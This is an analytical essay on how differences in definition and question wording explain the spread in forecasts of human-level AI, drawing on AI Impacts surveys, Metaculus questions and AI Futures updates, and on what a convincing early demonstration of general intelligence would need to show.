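AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted responded.

The survey asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked both groups to consider what is feasible, not what people adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in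 itself, such as sitting on a jury.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

Taken literally, this makes no sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, so FAOL could not come later than HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, asked whether the respondents really expected to have AI that does everything better than we do and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI, and the 69-year gap must come from the difference between the questions.

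However, the questions differed in more than their definitions, and Grace and colleagues list several possible causes:

- Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The FAOL group first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them more cautious.
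- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have predicted when machines would actually take over the work, despite the instructions.

The last explanation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives separate forecasts for ability and adoption. He sees a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it becomes able to. That is one person's opinion about half of one kind of work, but researchers would have to expect much slower adoption than he does for adoption to explain a 69-year gap.

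The raw answers show that the gap is not a product of the curve-fitting either. These are the median responses from the 2023 survey, as given by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The survey also shows how much a question's format matters when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. Changing only the format therefore doubled the forecast wait. Some of the 69-year gap may also come from how the questions were asked, so we can't attribute all of it to the definition.

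The definition can also change when other people report the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is far easier to meet. Under it, a long gap before full automation would not be puzzling.

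AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, the forecast now gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. The survey team still does not know why the two dates are so far apart. The response rate was 10%, and the team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

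| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both dates in this table moved earlier each time, so under either definition, AI researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did in 2022. The table does not show when it will actually arrive.

### Asking about several milestones

An early survey used four milestones rather than relying on one definition. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) asked 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference in Washington when AI would reach each one: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as an American third grader (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level.

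The participants agreed that superhuman AI would come no earlier than the other three milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes the test has to hide its superior abilities. Another argued that the test requires everything a Nobel-winning AI would need, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third expected the school milestone to come first, since better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a child.

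If the survey had asked only about "human-level AI", two people who agreed about all four milestones could have given dates decades apart because one was thinking of the school exam and the other of the Nobel prize. Asking about each milestone separately also revealed real disagreement that a single date would have hidden. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports strong disagreement about the timing and order of the milestones. The sample was tiny, though, and people who attend an AGI conference are likely to be more optimistic about AGI than other AI researchers.

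Goertzel and colleagues also describe two earlier polls. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of respondents said computers would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In an online survey a year later, most of the 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence within about 50 years. Simulating every aspect of a mind is arguably harder than outperforming it, but the two polls also had different kinds of respondents, so nobody can now tell how much of the difference came from the question.

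### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events. Two of its best-known questions define general AI as a single system that can pass every test on a list. The system must also be unified rather than a bundle of specialised programs, so that it could, for example, explain how it solved a maths problem.

To count as "weakly general AI", a system must:

1. Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019.
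2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The system has to work out what "it" refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
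4. Learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from what appears on the screen, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

To count as the "first general AI system", a system must:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware.
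3. Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, at the first attempt.

These definitions are operational, but each depends on tests that were current when someone wrote the question. The Loebner Prize has ended, so somebody now has to judge what would have won it. Old SAT papers are on the web, and developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, so a model could answer every maths question correctly and still fail because those papers were in its training data. A company with a very capable model may also see no reason to pay to teach it *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first question could then stay open for years after systems had become generally capable in any sense that mattered to the forecasters.

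The second question has similar problems. If enough of the official answers in one MMLU subject were wrong, a machine that knew the subject perfectly would score below 75%. A system could also pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, because it might have memorised the answers or been trained by a robotics company specifically to build model cars. Metaculus can also accept a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, so the question can be resolved without anyone running all the tests, which makes it more important that the developers are right.

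Between November 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved nine months later, from November 2027 to August 2028. Over the same period, the median for the first general AI system moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. It would be odd for the two forecasts to move in opposite directions if both simply tracked progress in AI.

One possible explanation is that forecasters on the first question were by then waiting for someone to run an unusual combination of tests, rather than for better AI. If the chance of this happening in any given month stayed the same, the median date would always be equally far in the future, so after eight months without a result it would be eight months later. This is close to what happened. It is not proof, because the forecasters may have changed, and some may have had reasons to expect slower progress on a particular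 test.

### Different events or different views of the world?

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In spring 2026, the institute asked them when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answer was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

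People can easily drop this condition when they quote the date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If one person held both median views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Their overall chance would therefore reach 50% only after 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses milestones within AI companies instead. One milestone, the *automated coder*, is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

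Part of that shift came from Kokotajlo changing how long a time horizon he thought the milestone required. The forecasts used METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced the task length to one year after seeing how good Claude Opus 4.6 was.

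If an AI's time horizon doubles every T months, making the required horizon r times as long delays the milestone by

T · log₂(r)

months. Kokotajlo estimated a doubling time of four months, so reducing the requirement to a third of its former length brings the date forward by 4 × 1.58, or about six months. That is roughly a third of the total shift. The calculation is only approximate, because the group's model lets the doubling time change. The group has since become less happy with the measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

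The formula also explains why definitions matter much more to some forecasters than to others. If the doubling time is four months, a requirement a thousand times as demanding delays the date by a little over three years. If it is two years, the delay is about twenty years. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will therefore think most arguments about where to draw the line are unimportant, because they expect AI to pass all the proposed lines within a short time. But the formula applies only when the definitions lie on the same scale. We can't use it to estimate how much longer we would have to wait if we added plumbing to a definition based on programming.

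In November 2026, the AI Futures group published much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. That is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that a *top-expert-dominating AI* will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

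| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
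| AI Impacts, December 2024 | FAOL | 50% by 2098 |

We can sometimes work out whether two forecasts in this table disagree about the world. An AI that was better than top experts at virtually all tasks would almost certainly outperform 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical occupations. Yet the AI Futures group gives the first, harder event a fairly good chance before 2028, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the second about a 40% chance by 2050. The difference in definitions cannot explain this gap, since it should make the AI Futures date later. The panel would also have to agree that AGI had arrived, which might add a delay, but hardly one of twenty years. The two groups must disagree about how fast AI will improve, or have been working from different evidence.

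The panel and the AI Futures group had different evidence, because the panel answered about six months earlier. The AI Futures group changed its forecasts mainly because of a METR report, published on 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. This surprised even the group. But Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't check how convincing it is. This disagreement would remain even if everyone adopted the same definition.

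In other cases we cannot tell whether two forecasts differ because of their definitions. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is about five years later than the AI Futures date for a superhuman AI researcher, but the Metaculus system must also build a model car. Metaculus forecasters might agree with AI Futures about research and think that robots will take longer, or they might expect slower progress in general.

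Comparing the AI Impacts survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is even harder. HLMI is more demanding than the panel's version of AGI because it includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers. The AI Impacts respondents nevertheless put HLMI eight years earlier than the panel put AGI, which suggests they are more optimistic. But their date for FAOL is 48 years later than the panel's date for AGI, which makes them look much more pessimistic. Until someone explains the gap between HLMI and FAOL, neither date is a safe basis for comparing the two groups.

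Even the answers to a single question can be hard to interpret. Adamczewski looked at the chances researchers gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The researchers might hold two opposing views about the future of AI, or they might have read the question in two different ways, for instance with some counting adoption and others not. The HLMI answers do not split so sharply.

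### What a vague forecast can still tell us

How much the definition changes a forecast depends on how likely we require the event to be, so it is too strong to conclude from the dates in the table below that forecasts of human-level AI are worthless. The table gives the years by which the average 2023 respondent gave HLMI and FAOL various chances of arriving. The first row comes from Grace and colleagues and the others from Adamczewski, whose calculation puts the 50% year for FAOL at 2110 instead of 2116.

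| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

These researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2037 under either definition. This is Fine's supervaluation applied to real forecasts. A government deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival could use that result without choosing a definition. A pension fund that wanted to know when human workers would almost certainly be obsolete would learn little, because the answer ranges from 2110 to 2843 depending on the definition. The latest dates are also the least reliable, since they depend heavily on the shape of the curves that the analysts fitted.

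A range like this depends on which definitions it includes. If we added one based on a short conversation, one end of the range might already be in the past. A single combined date does not solve the problem. Adamczewski pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL and gets a 50% year of 2073. If respondents took both questions to describe the same event, pooling averages out some of the effect of the wording. But if they had two events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski recommends against reporting only the 50% year, and prefers to say that the event is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

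A clear definition also leaves plenty of uncertainty. The 20% and 80% dates for HLMI alone are 79 years apart, more than the gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL. An online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Given that definition, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible. Some of them may have disagreed about what current systems can do, but "a wide range" and "well-trained" also leave a lot of room for interpretation.

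Vagueness matters more when a forecast gives a narrow range of dates for an event that people define very differently. After the METR report, Eli Lifland of AI Futures wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3–12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee's reply that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. A year from now, people may not be able to agree on whether Lifland's fear has come true.

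Named milestones make this less likely. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below, whereas the AI Futures group considers it likely. Because they use the same milestone, their disagreement is about the world, and it is fairly small. Precise predictions can also reveal mistakes. Less than three months before its November update, the group forecast how much AI would be speeding up AI progress. Even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up the group later inferred from METR's report, so the group could see that its model had probably gone wrong and start looking for the reason.

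But a named milestone can be hard to observe. No company is likely to face a choice between firing all its researchers and giving up AI, so someone will have to judge what a company would choose. That choice might also depend on things other than the AI's ability, such as the price of computing power. The Metaculus questions are easier to check, but they involve tasks with model cars and old video games, which don't interest many of the people who want to know when human-level AI will arrive.

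Mowshowitz defends the use of milestones that have no exact starting point, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly takes over the work of improving AI. He finds it useful to talk about a point where this has clearly begun, with people less and less involved and progress continuing to speed up. If that takes a few months to become clear, a forecast of 2027 will be hard to score only if the change happens around the beginning or end of the year.

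## What would a convincing early demonstration of general intelligence have to show?

In a 2011 interview, Goertzel, who had surveyed AGI researchers about timelines, coined the term "AGI Sputnik moment." It means a demonstration, made before human-level AI arrives, that is impressive enough to convince non-specialists that AGI is feasible.

### The AGI Sputnik moment

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. It did little more than circle the Earth and emit radio beeps, but it convinced the public that space technology worked, and both superpowers then funded space projects for many years. LessWrong's glossary entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* explains that Goertzel wanted the general public and private organisations to reach a similar conclusion about AGI. If the analogy holds, a machine could convince them without being human-level, just as Sputnik convinced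 the public without reaching the Moon.

Goertzel wanted a Sputnik moment largely because he needed money for OpenCog, his own AGI project. In *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that his company could pay for only a small amount of OpenCog work, through commercial projects that happened to improve the software. He described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and said his estimate had hardly changed in five years. He expected new investment after a Sputnik moment to put AGI built by computer scientists ahead of rival approaches such as brain simulation.

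Goertzel also saw a danger in a Sputnik moment. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) expected development to speed up so much afterward that any attempt to regulate it would be futile or dangerous. They therefore wanted researchers to put more effort into AGI safety beforehand.

Sputnik had two advantages that an AGI demonstration may lack. Amateur radio operators in many countries could pick up its radio signal, so nobody had to take the Soviet government's word that the satellite was in orbit. And everyone agreed on what being in orbit meant.

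### Persuasion and evidence

A demonstration can persuade the public without giving experts good evidence. A result is good evidence of general intelligence if a general system would probably produce it and a special-purpose one probably would not. We can express this as a ratio:

(chance of the result if the system is general) / (chance of the result if the system is special-purpose)

Someone in 1958 might have given a general machine a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion and a special-purpose machine a 5% chance, which is a ratio of 18. Once engineers know how to build a special-purpose champion, the second chance also rises to about 90%. The ratio is then 1, and a win is no longer evidence that the machine is general.

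Most people watching a public demonstration don't know how easily a special-purpose program could do the same thing. They tend to judge it by the abilities a person would need, and a person who plays chess like a grandmaster can also cook dinner and read a contract. Funders can make the same mistake. Rohrer, a roboticist, warns in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* that narrowing the task and building in knowledge of it can produce far more eye-catching results, which attract attention, "particularly from funding sources". If he is right, a team that wants a Sputnik moment has a strong reason to build something narrow.

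### Why chess was not enough

In 1958, Newell and his colleagues considered that a chess machine might rely on a trick, but wrote that no such trick was in sight. The trick turned out to be mostly speed. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips, and grandmasters helped its engineers improve how it judged them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to other problems unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

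Adams and colleagues say much the same about Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To move Watson into insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and score new data by hand. They compare this to operating on a person's brain each time that person faces a new sort of task.

In his essay on AGI for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have seen a self-driving car as good as Google's as a sign that AGI had arrived. The car has to act by itself, at high speed, in a complicated and uncertain world. But Google made the problem easier in a way he might not have thought of, by first mapping almost every road and car park in the country in great detail.

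AI researchers sometimes complain that sceptics move the goalposts, since people stop calling something AI once a machine can do it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on whether there will be clear warning of AGI, offers a good reply. We don't know in advance which tasks have shortcuts. Suppose researchers list twenty tasks that seem to need general intelligence, and three of them have unnoticed shortcuts. Machines will probably do those three first. The early successes are therefore a biased sample, and we may learn more from each one about the task than about the machine. Yudkowsky thinks that when Deep Blue won, people mostly learned that a program could play chess well without techniques that generalise easily.

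He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. After looking at the paper on its design, he thought it applied fairly general methods to Go, and that existing techniques would probably go further towards generality than he had expected. Both programs beat champions at a board game, but AlphaGo was more informative because of how it was built.

A sceptic could abuse this reply by claiming after every success that the machine must have used a shortcut. Anyone who claims this should be able to predict what the machine cannot do. For example, someone who said that Deep Blue had only a method for chess could have correctly predicted that it would be unable to play draughts. If a machine also succeeds at related tasks, the sceptic was probably wrong about the shortcut, and it would be unfair to demand another test without a new reason.

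### Why there may be no agreed alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that any event before AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is close. He begins with an experiment, published in 1968, in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires as smoke entered the room. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reacted to the smoke or reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

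Yudkowsky's explanation is that everyone looks calm while checking how others are reacting. A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He thinks signs of AGI will always be like the smoke, because someone can argue that the latest achievement was easier than it looked.

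Past predictions partly support him. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If people this close to the work misjudged it, the public is unlikely to recognise the signs.

Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, the puzzles Metaculus uses about what words like "it" refer to. He took their hesitation as evidence that they had no detailed model of future progress. Without such a model, it is hard to say beforehand which result would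 be a sign that AGI is near.

However, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Perhaps researchers could choose a fairly arbitrary achievement in advance and train themselves to act when it happens. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has suggested similar signals, which he calls canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that canaries help only if they collapse well before AGI arrives.

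Yudkowsky's argument does not rule out a Sputnik moment, because Goertzel needed investors to be convinced, which can happen while experts are still arguing. Yudkowsky was worried about people who put off AI safety work until everyone agrees it is time to start. In the passage from his essay in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, he warns that people who refuse to act without an alarm will act too late to help much, even in the best case.

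### The coffee test and the robot student

In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home and has to knock, explain why it is there and wait to be invited in. It then finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.

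Adams and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to cheat on the test. A team could give the robot a database of every coffee machine ever made, but programming the movements for each machine in every possible kitchen would take far too much work. They argued that the only reasonably practical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar household chore.

This argument depends on the budget. A company that wanted a Sputnik moment might spend far more on a coffee robot than the coffee was worth. It could record people using thousands of machines in thousands of kitchens, train the robot to imitate them, and give it a list of useful questions to ask the householder. The robot might then pass the test in almost any house and still be unable to make toast. Even if Adams and colleagues are right about the cost, the test would show that the robot could learn household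 chores, which are very different from law or chemistry.

Goertzel's robot college student test is probably harder. The robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and get a degree. But universities publish their syllabuses, and many old exam papers are available, so a team could prepare a program for one degree. The machine could also have most of the course material stored before the first lecture. A degree is usually evidence of learning, but the machine's degree would only show what it already contained.

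The requirement to study "in the same way as humans" closes some of these gaps, if it means the robot must do laboratory work, contribute to seminars and complete group projects. It would help more if the examiners chose the degree after the team had finished the robot and included a course on something invented that year.

Competitors have already found shortcuts in versions of the Turing test. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of judges that it was human (Wikipedia, *Artificial general intelligence*). It claimed to be a 13-year-old boy, which gave it an excuse for not knowing things. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) reports that programs in the Loebner Prize contest had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges. Andrew Ng thinks this may have mattered more than showing any intelligence.

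### Can anyone measure partial progress?

In his survey of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) concluded that testing for the full achievement of human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward, but that measures of partial progress are more controversial. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) had earlier suggested that the difficulty may lie in general intelligence itself, not in researchers' failure to think of a good test.

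They suppose that human-level AGI depends on several components working closely together. In their simplified example, a system with all ten components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They call this *cognitive synergy*. They add that for any particular task, someone can build a much simpler program that outperforms the six-component system, perhaps because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. They call the combination of these two claims *tricky cognitive synergy*.

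Some invented scores out of 100 show what would follow.

| System | Making coffee | Questions about a story | A new video game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI project with six components | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coffee robot | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Story program | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| AGI project with all ten components | 90 | 90 | 90 |

An investor who compared the first two systems on the coffee test would back the coffee robot, even though the other project is more than halfway to AGI. Using several tests would not help much, because someone could combine the coffee robot with the story program and still beat the unfinished AGI. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that a lack of impressive early results may not mean a project is on the wrong path.

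This conclusion is convenient for people with an unfinished AGI project. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated this suspicion and wrote that they would love a rigorous test to convince sceptics and funders. Still, an investor who accepted their argument would have no way to tell a project with six good components from one that would never work.

If general intelligence were always as tricky as their hypothesis suggests, a system without an essential component should do badly at nearly everything. We can now check this prediction against large language models. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and lower on none, even though both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. A single model could also translate, summarise, write code and answer exam questions, tasks for which researchers used to build separate programs. Language models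 improved at many tasks long before there was any agreement that AGI had arrived.

Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that an ability on a test is not the same as a component of a mind. They also expected many routes to AGI, and language models may be on one that is less tricky than OpenCog's. Or language models may not be on a route to AGI at all, in which case their scores would not be partial progress. Any of these replies could be right, but they support only a much weaker claim, that some AGI designs may show little until they are nearly complete. Part of the original argument still holds, because a contest on any one task can favour the narrow system. An ordinary chess program, for example, could easily beat GPT-4 at chess.

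In a comment on the 2011 post, a reader suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, which is awarded for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by tweaking existing methods and that dramatic gains would be extremely hard, with perhaps nothing feasible in between. Compressing text is closely related to predicting it. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, a suitable program can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Developers train language models to predict text, and as the models got better at it they also became useful for more tasks, so intermediate progress was possible. Goertzel may still have been right about the prize itself, because its rules count the size of the decompression program and so exclude large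 language models.

### A roadmap and its warning

Adams and colleagues were more hopeful about measuring partial progress, even though Goertzel was one of them. Their roadmap came from a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. They listed 14 areas of human competence, from perception and memory to social interaction. They thought a system that did well on tasks covering half of these areas, in several settings, would represent very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to the goal. If tricky cognitive synergy were true, a project with half the components of AGI would have far fewer than half of the competences.

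They adapted eight characteristics of a suitable test from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray:

1. The environment is complex and contains varied objects with internal structure.
2. It changes, and the system cannot rely on a fixed list of the things it may meet.
3. It has patterns that matter over both short and long periods.
4. Other agents affect how well the system does.
5. Tasks can be complex, varied and new.
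6. The system's interactions with its surroundings are complex and limited.
7. The system has limited computing power.
8. It exists for a long time and keeps running between tasks.

Chess is complex and has an opponent, but it fails the second condition, because no new kind of piece ever appears on the board.

Adams and colleagues also listed requirements for the system itself. The first is that new tasks must not require reprogramming. Laird and Wray had asked for a fixed structure for all tasks, but the roadmap allows the structure to change dramatically, as a child's brain does, provided that the system makes the changes rather than the programmer.

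The roadmap has seven scenarios if we count its two kinds of preschool separately. Each leaves out something that another includes.

| Scenario | What the system does | What it mostly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learns many games, including ones unknown to its developers, from the picture, sound and score | Conversation and physical work |
| Robot preschool | Plays, builds and talks as a young child might | Adult knowledge |
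| Virtual preschool | Does the same with a simulated body | Adult knowledge and real objects |
| Reading | Works through the school reading curriculum and its tests | Acting in a changing environment |
| Stories and scenes | Retells a story as a film, or a film in words | Affecting what happens |
| High school | Joins a real class as a character on a screen | Seeing, hearing and moving |
| Coffee | Makes coffee in a strange house | Academic knowledge |

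In the high-school scenario, hidden staff may help recognise speech and gestures, without the students knowing. This is a sensible way to study learning before those problems are solved, but it would be a scandal in a public demonstration.

Passing a long list of tasks would not be enough either, because a program could recognise each task and hand it to a specialist program written for it. Adams and colleagues warn about this "big switch statement". To discourage it, they suggest a few dozen related tasks in a setting the team cannot predict, such as any preschool or any textbook.

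Their main warning was that a team that does not carefully specify the system, tasks and environment may produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers find exceedingly difficult to duplicate. They noted that almost every AI project with a robot or simulated body had used its own incompatible set-up. RoboCup, a robot football league, was an exception, since teams in some divisions used identical commercial robots and could change only the software. But football was too narrow to test for AGI.

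### What makes a good test?

Rohrer proposed seven criteria for an AGI benchmark. It should measure what researchers care about, require a broad range of abilities, and give a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. It should also be cheap to run and simple enough to explain to a high school graduate. It should work for both primitive and advanced systems, and score them on how well they perform tasks, regardless of method.

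His example of a bad measure is a company judging itself by how few injuries its employees report, since it could get a perfect score by having nobody work. He also warns that researchers need to know how people do on a test before they use it to judge machines. Rats sometimes do better than humans at weighing risks and rewards, so a machine that outscored humans on a test of that skill might only match a rat.

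These criteria conflict. A broad test costs more and is harder to explain. Judging only performance makes a comparison fair to every approach, but it leaves out how the machine did the task, and we know that Deep Blue's victory did not generalise from looking at how it played. A benchmark that researchers use every week can reasonably favour low cost. For a demonstration meant to convince a sceptic, it makes more sense to pay for a broad test and an inspection of the system.

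Ng proposed his *Turing-AGI test* in January 2026. A judge designs several days of work for either an AI or a skilled professional to do on a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. For instance, the judge might train the worker as a call-centre operator, have them take calls, and give them feedback as they go. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

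Ng does not reveal the task in advance because developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to the fixed sets of questions that most benchmarks use. A fixed set also covers only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge can ask for anything.

Goertzel wanted a success that would attract investment, whereas Ng would be pleased if every system failed, because he thinks exaggerated claims about AGI could create a bubble and then a collapse in funding.

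His test deals well with the problems of the chess match, but it needs more detail. He defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and running a call centre for three days is only one such task. He does not say how many jobs the judges should test, or how skilled the human should be. The test also leaves out physical work, so a machine that could never make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen could pass it.

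### A checklist

We can combine these proposals into seven things that a careful sceptic could reasonably ask for.

1. *Unseen tasks.* People outside the team should choose the tasks after the team has finished the system. Otherwise, the team can prepare for them, as Google did by mapping the roads.

2. *Breadth.* The tasks should be a random selection from a wide range, and there should be a lot of them. If a system passes n randomly chosen tasks without failing any, we can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 3/n of the whole range. Thirty passes in a row are therefore compatible with failing one task in ten, and it takes about 300 to bring this down to one in a hundred.

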